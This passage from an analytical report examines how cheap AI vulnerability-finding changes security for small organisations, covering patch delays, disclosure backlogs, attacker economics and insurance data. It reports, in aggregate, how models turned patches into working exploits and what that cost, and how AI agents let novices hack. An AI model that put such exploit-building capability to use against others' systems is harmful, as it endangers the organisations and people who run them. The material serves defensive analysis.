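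For checking its own code and settings, a small firm can probably use models at least as good as those available to a criminal without special access. Such a criminal is limited to open-weight models and whatever the safeguards on commercial models let through. The firm can use both too, and it can honestly say that it is testing its own systems. If it scans with a current commercial model, that model will usually be ahead of the open-weight models a criminal can download, by roughly the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured. The firm loses this advantage if it scans once and doesn't return to the code for a year.

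Open-weight models can still do harm despite parity. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it, and expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry. Small firms without anyone to install urgent fixes may find that period especially hard.

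A state may have models that no small firm can buy, whether it builds its own, steals one or gets early access from a developer. If it had a model as good as Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would have been ahead of ordinary customers for up to six months. A small firm that scanned with a better model in October could remove flaws the state hadn't used yet, but not an intruder already inside. States with secret models may be further ahead, and outsiders can't measure by how much. But politically sensitive attacks don't always need such models. Researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, according to Axios.

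Most small firms are of little interest to a state with a secret model, and they would need much more than a better scanner to keep such a state out. Volunteer projects whose code runs inside banks and ministries have more reason to want restricted models, because a state may want to break into those institutions and can search the projects' code as thoroughly as it likes. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects' code with a GLM model, but a project that relies on that alone would be using a model that any attacker can download.

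## Why do flaws that AI finds stay open?

A flaw that AI has found can still do harm until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Searching for flaws now costs little, but most of the later steps can't happen until people act, from the volunteers who maintain a program's code to whoever restarts the computers at a dental practice.

### From report to installed patch

In 2026, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers have since patched it, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report on the project.

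Whoever finds such a flaw checks that it is real and reports it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers decide how serious it is, write and test a patch, and release a new version. Because wolfSSL is a library, the maker of each device that uses it then has to build the new version into the device's software, and the device's owner has to install the update. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

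The best recent measurements of these delays come from different kinds of software. The first row below is from Anthropic's progress report. The other two are from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of known flaws.

| Step | Delay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch | 2 weeks on average | Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, up to May 2026 |
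| Releasing the patch | 19 days (median) | 18 fixes to the Firefox browser, early 2026 |
| Installing the patch | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, forced restart on day 11 | Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service |

All three figures are probably better than usual. The two-week average can include only patched flaws, and by 22 May maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox and Autopatch because both are fast, and they say businesses typically take weeks or months to deal with a flaw. In the UK government's survey, far fewer small organisations than large ones had a policy of prompt updates, so small organisations may well take longer.

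### What became of the Glasswing flaws

In the first month of Project Glasswing, about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 10,000 the partners have fixed, although Mozilla reported fixing 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, and its dashboard shows the results from a year of searching (Anthropic, 2026).

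| Open-source findings at 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

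Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The longest queue was for outside review, an earlier step that more than 31,000 findings had not been through. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. More than 4,000 confirmed findings had not reached a maintainer. Some were probably already known, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it and the security firms lacked the capacity to report them.

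The backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 findings and 421 patches on the same dashboard around early September. Over the next two months, the models added about 11,800 findings and maintainers added 208 patches. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch the flaws already reported to them.

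That estimate is rough, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and will never fix some of the others. Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421. The ledger listed 245 findings as withdrawn. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. The backlog may therefore be less dangerous than its size suggests, but outsiders can't check most of it.

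Companies have fixed their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's managed scanner used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though many may have been minor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A company can tell its staff to fix its code, while Anthropic has to persuade open-source volunteers to spend their free time on the flaws it reports.

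### The load on volunteer projects

The curl project has had to deal with worthless AI-written reports and later with good ones. In January 2026 it received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had already tried making people declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts. On 1 February, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

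The worthless reports then almost disappeared, probably as much because of better models as because of the missing rewards. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the earlier rate. Good reports are harder to cope with because a maintainer can't throw them away.

Anthropic offers important open-source projects a free service called OSS Scanner, which searches their code from time to time, and curl joined in late October. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers made of the 45:

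| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

So 41 of the 45 reports described something worth fixing, but only five were security problems. If each report took 45 minutes to check and each fix took two hours, the figures used for the 50-person firm, this one email would take the project about 116 hours to handle, or almost three weeks of full-time work. Stenberg also finds AI-written reports far too long. He thinks curl should reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

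Leaving would have a downside too. An Anthropic researcher using the same scanner found one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, which might have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would have been very difficult, but the curl project still rated the flaw high severity.

Curl's maintainers say the flood of reports has pushed them close to their limit. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but sees no way to avoid that. Unlike many volunteer projects, curl has a few maintainers who sell support for it, which gives them some financial reason to keep up with the reports.

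The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, has many more developers than curl, and companies employ a lot of them. Anthropic's dashboard lists two serious kernel flaws that an ordinary user could exploit to gain more control of a machine. But after the kernel's developers fix such a flaw, the fix takes more steps to reach users than a curl fix does, because every distributor and device maker has to pass it on to its own users.

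Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic agrees a pace with a project before sending a large batch, and tries to include a patch with each report. But from January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Maintainers who have already missed the 90-day deadline for a serious flaw get 30 more days.

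Anthropic's reason is that when one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw quiet protects users for less time than it used to. Garrity's figures offer some support, since maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic will still negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

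The change helps a small organisation if the deadline makes the maintainers work faster. If they are already working as fast as they can, more flaws will become public before there is a patch, and the organisation can do little except switch off the affected program or disconnect it from the internet.

### Why a published patch creates a deadline

A patch shows which part of a program its makers changed, which gives a skilled reader a good idea of what was wrong. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is still running a program with a flaw that strangers can work out.

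This used to matter less because few experts could turn a patch into an exploit, and the work was slow. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much AI shortens the time between a fix and an exploit. Mythos Preview produced exploits for eight of 18 Firefox fixes, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. It also produced eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. These tests left out several parts of a real attack, such as finding victims and avoiding detection. The Firefox tests also used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript.

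Other prices vary widely. *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* (Paganini, 2026) describes a Chrome exploit built in April, mostly with Opus 4.6. By September, Ament and colleagues' Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each. That month, a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome in a session that Fasano and colleagues priced at $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026). The tasks differed, so these prices can't show how fast costs are falling. But even $2,000 is little to a criminal who can reuse one exploit against thousands of organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws as one method of opportunistic criminals who use AI.

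Installing updates promptly doesn't fully protect an organisation. In Xiao and colleagues' test, attackers could have seen the fixes a median of 19 days before users received them, because Firefox's developers write their code in public. Mythos Preview's first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the patched browser came out. A bakery that installs every update within an hour of its release would still have been exposed for those 18 days.

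### What slows small organisations

A small organisation often doesn't know it has the affected software. Libraries such as wolfSSL and curl come inside other products, so a firm that has never heard of them may run several copies. NIST's advice to list hardware and software helps, but the label on a security camera doesn't name the libraries inside it.

Firms also delay updates for fear of breaking things, which used to be fairly sensible. Suppose that one update in a hundred breaks something, at a cost of $5,000, and that the maker withdraws bad updates within a week. Waiting a week then saves $50 on average. If a break-in would cost the firm $100,000, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the week is below one in 2,000. When exploits usually took a month to appear, the chance in the first week was close to zero, but now the first week may be dangerous.

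Attackers never use most flaws against any particular firm, so waiting to fix a flaw can be right if nobody outside can reach the program. It is probably wrong for a browser or a system that lets staff log in from home. Official ratings are less helpful than they were for deciding which flaws can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

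Some equipment can't be updated as soon as a fix comes out. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial controls, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets, which may have fixed maintenance dates, promises of constant service, or built-in software that only the maker can change. The problem is worse for small organisations. A hospital with five scanners loses a fifth of its scanning capacity for an afternoon when it updates one, while a clinic with one scanner has to send its patients home.

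An expensive machine may also work only with old software, as the British manufacturer that couldn't qualify for Cyber Essentials found. If the supplier has gone out of business, there will be no more updates. A large firm might pay someone to rewrite the software, but a small one usually has to replace the machine, keep it off the network or accept the risk.

Small organisations can also expect more updates. One Palo Alto Networks release in spring 2026 contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects the number of patches it releases to keep rising for some time. A firm that installs all the patches as one bundle has little extra work, but one that checks each patch separately will fall behind.

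### Automatic updates and AI-written patches

Automatic updates remove much of the delay and cost almost nothing. Firefox downloads fixes in the background, so the user only has to restart it and doesn't need to know what the fixes are for. For ordinary office software, a 50-person firm that turns on automatic updates everywhere could easily install fixes sooner than a bank that tests each patch for two weeks.

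Hosted software runs on the provider's machines, so customers have nothing to install. When Cloudflare fixes a bug in its own systems, a bakery whose website depends on them benefits at the same time as a multinational. The customer still has to manage its own passwords and settings, and it can't make a slow provider fix bugs faster.

AI-written patches are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers rejected about four in ten, although those came from an older model. In curl's more recent experience, many of the 45 findings came with a suggested patch, and some of these patches were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. One finding was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. A small firm that accepted patches without review could have applied that change.

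One bad suggestion in 45 findings can't be used as an error rate, because not every finding had a patch and curl is unusually well-tested code. Anthropic also didn't say how many of the 2,100 patches from its managed scanner later turned out to be wrong. A bad patch can do more damage than a late one, because it may leave the flaw open while showing attackers where to look. Criminals can use AI to search fixes for omissions and similar mistakes, as Stenberg says crowds of researchers do as soon as curl announces a set of fixes.

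AI could help more with testing updates than with writing them. An agent could install an update on a copy of a firm's system, book a test appointment, print an invoice and report what broke. If this caught nine bad updates in ten, the expected cost of updating at once would fall from $50 to $5 in the example above, and waiting a week would be worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in were below one in 20,000. The agent would need access to the system and a working backup in case it made a mistake, and it couldn't test updates this way for the clinic's scanner, which it couldn't copy.

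The three delays in the table of measurements add up to 40 days: 14 to write a patch, 19 to release it and 7 to install it on most machines. If AI cut the time to write a patch to one day, the total would fall to 27. That would help against attackers who already know about the flaw. But attackers who learn of it from the published fix would still have 26 days to exploit it, because that period starts only after the patch is written.

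To shorten those 26 days, software makers have to release fixes sooner and users have to install them sooner. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from about once a month to about once a week. If every fix went into the next weekly update, the average wait for a release would drop from 19 days to about four. AI can make weekly releases easier by testing each one quickly, but Mozilla still had to decide to change its schedule. Someone at the dental practice also has to turn on automatic updates and let the computers restart overnight, which is free and doesn't require AI.

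## Does cheap attack make small actors worth attacking?

A dental practice that leaves its computers unpatched for a month may come to no harm, because nobody bothers to attack it. Many small organisations have relied on this, but AI makes doing so riskier because a cheap enough attack can be profitable even when the victim has little money. Records up to late 2025 show more insurance claims from small firms in some places but no general surge in attacks. One likely reason is that it is still hard to make money from a break-in.

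### Why attackers ignored most people

Herley (2016) pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most people can't be facing an attacker who keeps trying until something works. With two billion people online, even two million criminals would have a thousand potential victims each. Most people also neglect most precautions and rarely suffer for it. Security advice still often assumes such a persistent attacker, which means the defender has to block everything.

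Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained this by looking at criminals' profits. Criminals who want money will keep attacking only if their average takings, counting failed attacks, exceed their average costs. Those costs include finding victims and turning access into cash.

Mass attacks cost hardly any more when they reach twice as many people. Everyone has to defend against them, but they are easy to notice and attract rival criminals. Most kinds of attack, however, need separate work on each victim, such as researching a manager before writing a convincing message. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), argued that criminals who attack this way reach far fewer people and therefore need unusually valuable victims. Since a few people hold most of the wealth, these criminals do best to ignore nearly everyone.

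Attackers also have to work out who is worth attacking. Suppose that one target in 10,000 would be profitable and that an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley shows that the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Even after decades of research, a mammogram is positive only about 14 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. Without a very good sign, attackers lose money on unprofitable targets and have to leave most of the profitable ones alone.

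### When an attack costs $50

An attack pays when the chance of success times the takings exceeds the cost. If an attempt costs *C* and succeeds with chance *p*, the smallest target worth attacking yields

*C*/*p*

In an invented example, each attack costs a criminal $5,000 in skilled work and has a 10% chance of success, so only targets that would yield more than $50,000 are worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $50, that threshold drops to $500. (AISI's simulated attacks probably cost a few hundred dollars a run, which is between these two figures.) To raise the threshold back to $50,000, defenders would have to cut the chance of success a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%.

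Two extra defences that each stop nine attempts in ten would be enough if they failed independently. Often they don't, because one stolen password may get an attacker past both.

Cheaper attacks also make it easier to choose victims. If each attack costs a hundredth as much, Herley's attacker can make a profit when one in 2,000 succeeds, and needs only a sign that is five times as common among profitable targets as among others. A firm's size, its industry or an out-of-date login page might be enough.

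Murphy and Stone argue in a 2025 paper that AI will end the protection Herley described. Their paper is about "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. These organisations can be any size. One of the paper's examples is the credit agency Equifax, which had a security chief and regular audits but missed one old application when it installed a critical patch in 2017. Attackers took records on about 148 million Americans.

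Murphy and Stone think three things used to limit attacks on small organisations: attacks needed people at most stages, too few people had the skills, and the police sometimes caught attackers. AI agents can now do much of the work and coach beginners through the rest. They may also hide the reused code and working hours that investigators use to identify an attacker.

There is good evidence that attackers now need less skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes difficult hacking puzzles that most novices couldn't solve in 2025, even with eight hours and an AI chatbot. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an AI agent. RAND cautions that tests like these leave out the help that defenders get from AI.

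Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for what has traditionally protected small organisations. In its example, a software company with 50 staff faces little risk from expert hackers because they have better targets, not because its defences are good.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, extend the argument to unusual software. An exploit takes about as much work to develop whether a program has one user or a million, so attack has had its own minimum efficient scale, and attackers have concentrated on popular programs. A booking website that only one firm uses has been safer because an attacker could use an exploit for it against only that firm. If AI can write the exploit for $50, the firm loses that protection.

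AI might also increase what criminals earn from each victim. Criminals have mostly made the same demand of every victim, because tailoring demands took too long. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to read a victim's documents and work out what the victim would pay most to recover or keep secret.

This argument is about incentives, and the paper doesn't measure criminals' profits. It does list test results, including a 12.5% success rate for the best agent on a set of known flaws in real software. That is close to the 10% in the example above, but newer agents probably do better, and real networks may have defences that the test lacks.

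According to Murphy and Stone, a firm that waits until attacks increase before spending more on security could fare badly for two reasons. If many firms are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few specialists. Improvements are also slow, and Equifax had already spent two years on a modernisation plan when it was attacked.

### Can better defences attract AI attacks?

The $50 example assumes that every attacker already uses AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker's decision to adopt it. The attacker pays a fixed cost to start using AI, which makes attacks stronger against everyone. It also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by finding ways to avoid detection, but this second benefit depends on the victim having AI defences.

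If an attack would succeed half the time before either side adopts AI, Bono's formula for the chance of a breach simplifies to

*h*/(*h* + 1 + *δd*)

Here *d* is the amount of AI defence, *h* is the strength of the attack and *δ* is how well each unit of defence works. In this hypothetical case, the attacker's AI raises *h* from 1 to 2 and cuts *δ* from 1 to 0.25. A successful attack yields $100,000.

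| Units of defence | Chance of breach without attacker's AI | Chance of breach with it | Extra takings from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | $16,700 |
| 4 | 17% | 50% | $33,300 |
| 20 | 5% | 25% | $20,500 |
| 40 | 2% | 15% | $13,000 |

If AI costs the attacker $25,000 to adopt, adopting it is worthwhile only against the victim with four units. Ordinary methods already work well enough against the undefended victim, and the two best-defended victims are too hard to attack even with AI. The victim with four units therefore has the same 50% chance of a breach as if it had bought nothing, so it has wasted its money.

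Bono thinks this describes the past, because adopting AI now costs attackers almost nothing. With no fixed cost, the attacker in the example uses AI against all four victims. The undefended victim's risk rises to 67%, and each unit of defence now lowers it. So a small firm today needn't worry that buying some protection will provoke a stronger attack.

Bono also expects attackers to choose the target with the highest expected takings, which may not be the weakest. A 2% chance of stealing $10 million from a bank is worth $200,000, while a 50% chance of stealing $5,000 from a bakery is worth $2,500. An attacker with time for one victim will choose the bank. If better defences cut the chance of robbing the bank to one in 10,000, that attempt is worth only $1,000 and the bakery becomes the better target. Large organisations that defend themselves well can therefore push attackers towards small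 ones, although this matters less if an attacker's AI can attack both.

### What the records show

Murphy and Stone predicted that attacks would soon increase dramatically. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents between October 2024 and November 2025, including 7,256 at organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff. Nearly all the incidents at these smaller organisations involved a confirmed data leak, compared with about 70% of incidents overall. The report therefore probably omits many less serious incidents at smaller organisations.

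Nearly all the attackers in the small-firm breaches were outsiders who wanted money, while 13% of breaches in the full dataset involved espionage. This fits Herley's view that attackers with aims other than money concentrate on a few valuable targets.

Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew, about 96% had fewer than 1,000 staff. Almost all firms are that small, so this figure doesn't show that criminals prefer them. Larger organisations made up the other 4% of victims. If they are only 0.5% of all organisations, each is about eight times as likely as a smaller one to be a victim.

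Verizon says that many ransomware criminals attack whoever is exposed, whatever the victim's industry or revenue. Of the victims, 38% had compromised login details and 29% had unpatched flaws in internet-facing equipment. So small firms were already ransomware targets before AI made attacks cheap, but they largely escaped attacks that need skilled work on each victim.

Insurance claims are a better guide to trends, because insurers know how many customers of each size they have. A claim also usually requires a real loss, so the figures don't rise just because firms notice more failed attacks. Chubb's *Cyber Claims Report 2026* (2026) found that claims became much less frequent at US businesses of all sizes between 2020 and 2022, but describes a general increase among small and medium ones. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) found a clearer divide in Europe and the UK. Claims at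 another insurer, Coalition, rose by only 3% overall, according to Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026). The figures by size come from Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*.

| Insurer and region | Smaller firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|
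| Chubb, US | Cost per claim stable in 2025 | Cost per claim doubled to $4.4 million |
| Chubb, Europe and UK | Claims sharply more frequent and more costly | Claims at their least frequent in five years |
| Coalition | 1.21% made a claim, average loss $77,000 (down 15%) | 5.72% made a claim, average loss $268,000 (down 7%) |

In the American figures, "smaller" means revenue under $100 million for Chubb and under $25 million for Coalition, so many of these firms are much bigger than a bakery. Only the European figures show what we would expect if attackers were moving from large firms to small ones. Even those could partly reflect changes in which small firms buy insurance.

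Coalition's figures also help explain why small firms spend so little on security. A 1.21% chance of losing $77,000 is an expected loss of about $930 a year, while the 50-person firm's security bill came to $56,800. Even if attacks became ten times as common, the expected loss would be only $9,300. Uninsured losses and harm to customers would add to this, and insured firms probably have better defences than most. Still, a firm that considers only its own average losses has little reason to pay the whole bill.

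The UK government's survey uses a random sample, so it also gives a fair picture of the trend. The share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% and stayed there in the latest edition. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the fall came mainly from businesses with fewer than 50 staff identifying less phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Ransomware also fell, from 3% of businesses to 1%, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*.

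The fall in phishing is hard to interpret. Email filters may have improved, or AI may have made some fraudulent emails so convincing that staff no longer recognise them. The UK government warns that its figures probably leave out attacks that nobody noticed. But the proportion of breached businesses that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%, according to *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*. Businesses are more likely to notice lost revenue than a failed attack, so better detection probably doesn't explain much of this rise.

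These records mostly end before April 2026, so they don't cover the period after attackers got that year's much better models. They show no general surge in a year when criminals were already using AI. Most of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon examined used well-known techniques, and less than 2.5% used rare ones.

### AI-run campaigns

The first publicly known campaign in which a state-backed group had AI run most of the attack was aimed mainly at important targets. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes Anthropic's report on the group, which Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. The low-skilled hacker Uren described, who used AI to break into at least 14 companies, is closer to what Murphy and Stone predicted. But AI companies can report only the campaigns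 they notice, and they may investigate those with famous victims more closely.

The largest thefts still come from large targets. North Korean hackers stole $7.6 billion in cryptocurrency in 41 attacks during 2026, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). One theft, from the exchange Binance, accounted for $6.3 billion. The other 40 averaged about $32 million each, so a group with these skills would make less money by attacking small businesses.

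However, an attacker can gain more from a small organisation than the value of what it owns, by using it to reach a larger one. Axios reports that criminals and state hackers have long used state and local bodies as gateways to other targets. An attacker could use a town council's email account to deceive a ministry, and a small supplier may have a login to a large customer's network. In the break-even formula, the takings then depend on the larger organisation's wealth.

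### Fraud against individuals

AI may change fraud against individuals more than attacks on firms, because much of the cost of fraud is the time spent talking to victims. Herley noted that advance-fee scams, which promise a fortune in return for a small payment, start as mass emails but then need a person to write to everyone who replies. Suppose each conversation takes ten hours at $5 an hour and one in 50 ends in payment. To break even, the scammer needs $2,500 from each person who pays. If an AI can hold each conversation for $1, the scammer needs only $50, and people with very modest savings become worth targeting.

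Cheap AI conversation also weakens one of the defences Herley proposed, which is for people to answer scam emails without intending to pay. This wastes the scammer's time and makes the scam less profitable. But if an AI writes the scammer's replies, each of these people costs the scammer only about a dollar.

Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but that there is little systematic data on how common or harmful this is. Deception is a major source of firms' insurance claims. Email compromise and fraudulent transfers made up 58% of the claims reported to Coalition, according to Insurance Times. In tests of whether staff fall for fake messages, Verizon found that calls and texts had a 40% higher success rate than emails. AI can write the texts and imitate voices, but neither set of figures separates AI-assisted fraud from other fraud.

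### What still limits attackers

Getting the money is often harder than breaking in. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves who steal bank passwords need "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail, so criminals with millions of stolen passwords may be unable to use most of them. The WannaCry attack caused more than $4 billion in damage but brought in only about $250,000 in ransoms, according to Murphy and Stone.

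AI doesn't make these later steps a hundred times cheaper. Suppose that each successful attack also costs $10,000 in negotiation and laundering. The smallest worthwhile target now yields

*C*/*p* + $10,000

When the cost of an attempt falls a hundredfold, from $5,000 to $50, the smallest payment that makes an attack worthwhile falls less than sixfold, from $60,000 to $10,500. A firm that could pay only $2,000 would still not be worth attacking. AI might make negotiation cheaper too, but laundering the payment requires bank accounts, exchanges and people willing to take risks.

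Ransomware victims have also become less willing to pay. Verizon found that 69% didn't pay, compared with 65% a year earlier, according to SOCRadar. Verizon also found that the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Multiplying the share who paid by the median payment gives roughly $43,000 per victim, down from $52,500. With a 10% chance of breaking in, an attempt would bring in about $4,300 on average, which is less than the old cost of $5,000 but far more than the new cost of $50. The fall in ransoms is therefore much too small to offset a hundredfold fall in the cost of attacking.

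Some small victims do pay. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 72% of state and local government bodies paid, the highest share of any sector. Organisations with 100 to 250 staff were also less likely than those with 3,001 to 5,000 to stop an attack before the criminals could lock files or demand money (34% against 46%). Tested backups reduce what a criminal can charge for unlocking files, but a dental practice that has them may still pay to keep its patients' records private.

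Independent attackers also compete for the same victims, Herley argues, which lowers the return for each of them. If cheap AI brings in many more attackers, some will find that another gang has already locked the files or that the victim has no money left. This reduces criminals' profits but doesn't help the victim.

The risk of arrest still deters some people. Murphy and Stone mention an alleged Chinese hacker who was arrested on a trip to Italy, and governments that restrain their own hackers to avoid trouble abroad. AI may make it harder to identify an attacker from the code, but investigators can still trace the payments. A gang that takes $2,000 from each of a thousand firms has to collect a thousand payments, and each one gives investigators another chance to identify the gang.

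None of this deters people who don't want money. Herley's account covers only attackers who need to make a profit. A former employee with a grudge against the dental practice might never have spent $5,000 on an attack that would earn nothing, but might well spend $50.

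## Can one defence protect everyone who uses it?

A bakery can't make itself a hundred times harder to attack now that attacks are a hundred times cheaper, but it shares most of its software with millions of other organisations. Whoever removes a flaw from that software removes it for all of them. Developers can now use AI to prove that some widely used code is free of whole classes of flaws. These proofs don't stop attackers from stealing passwords or deceiving staff, which is how they have often got around earlier free defences.

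### Paying once for every user

A firm that watches its own network protects only itself, so the bakery next door still needs its own alerts and someone to read them. Hardening shared software can protect many organisations at once. If someone spends $1 million removing flaws from a library that 10 million organisations use, the work costs ten cents per organisation, and another million users would not increase the total. In the formula *F*/*n* + *c*, *n* is now the number of organisations that use the library and *c* is only the cost of installing an update, so the bakery's own size no longer matters.

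Breunig drew a similar conclusion from the proof-of-work argument. After security scares involving two popular packages, some programmers wanted AI to write private replacements for open-source libraries. Breunig thinks this could be a mistake, because the companies that rely on a library may together spend more tokens on securing it than any one firm could spend on its own version. Willison agrees that sharing this cost makes open-source libraries more valuable.

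Breunig also raises the objection that attackers will spend more on a popular library because a flaw in it is worth more. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows what they can gain. It was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, and the flawed code had been in use for two years. According to Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code* (2026), anyone on the internet could use the flaw to read 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, including passwords and private keys, and two-thirds of the web's encrypted traffic was exposed.

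Sharing a defence can still benefit its users, even though it gives attackers a bigger prize. In the earlier example of a program with 20 flaws, the defender could find nearly all of them for a finite sum, however much attackers spent. A million users can raise that sum more easily than one firm can, though they may not do so.

### Who pays and who free-rides

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian studies systems whose safety depends on several people's efforts. He compares them to a walled city, whose safety might depend on the builders' combined work, on the lowest point of the wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

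| Varian's case | What safety depends on | Who pays | A likely example in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Everyone's effort added together | The party with the most to gain per dollar | Searching a library for flaws |
| Best effort | The largest single effort | The party with the most to gain per dollar | Proving a library correct |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Everyone, but only as much as the least motivated party will | A network that several firms can log in to |

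In the total-effort and best-effort cases, everyone else free-rides. Suppose that a bank would lose $1 million if attackers exploited a library, and that each of 10,000 bakeries would lose $20,000. Each unit of searching costs $10,000. After *x* units, the chance of a successful attack is e⁻ˣ, so each unit cuts it by about 63%. A user who would lose *v* stops paying when more searching would cost more than it saves, which happens at

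*x* = ln(*v*/10,000)

The bank pays for 4.6 units, or $46,000, and the chance of an attack falls to 1%. A bakery on its own would have paid for 0.7 units, but now it pays nothing, because another unit would cost it $10,000 and save it at most $200.

The bakeries are much safer than they could have made themselves, but the bank buys too little defence for the group as a whole. All the users together have $201 million at stake. If they decided jointly, they would buy 9.9 units, spending an extra $53,000 to cut their total expected loss from about $2 million to $10,000.

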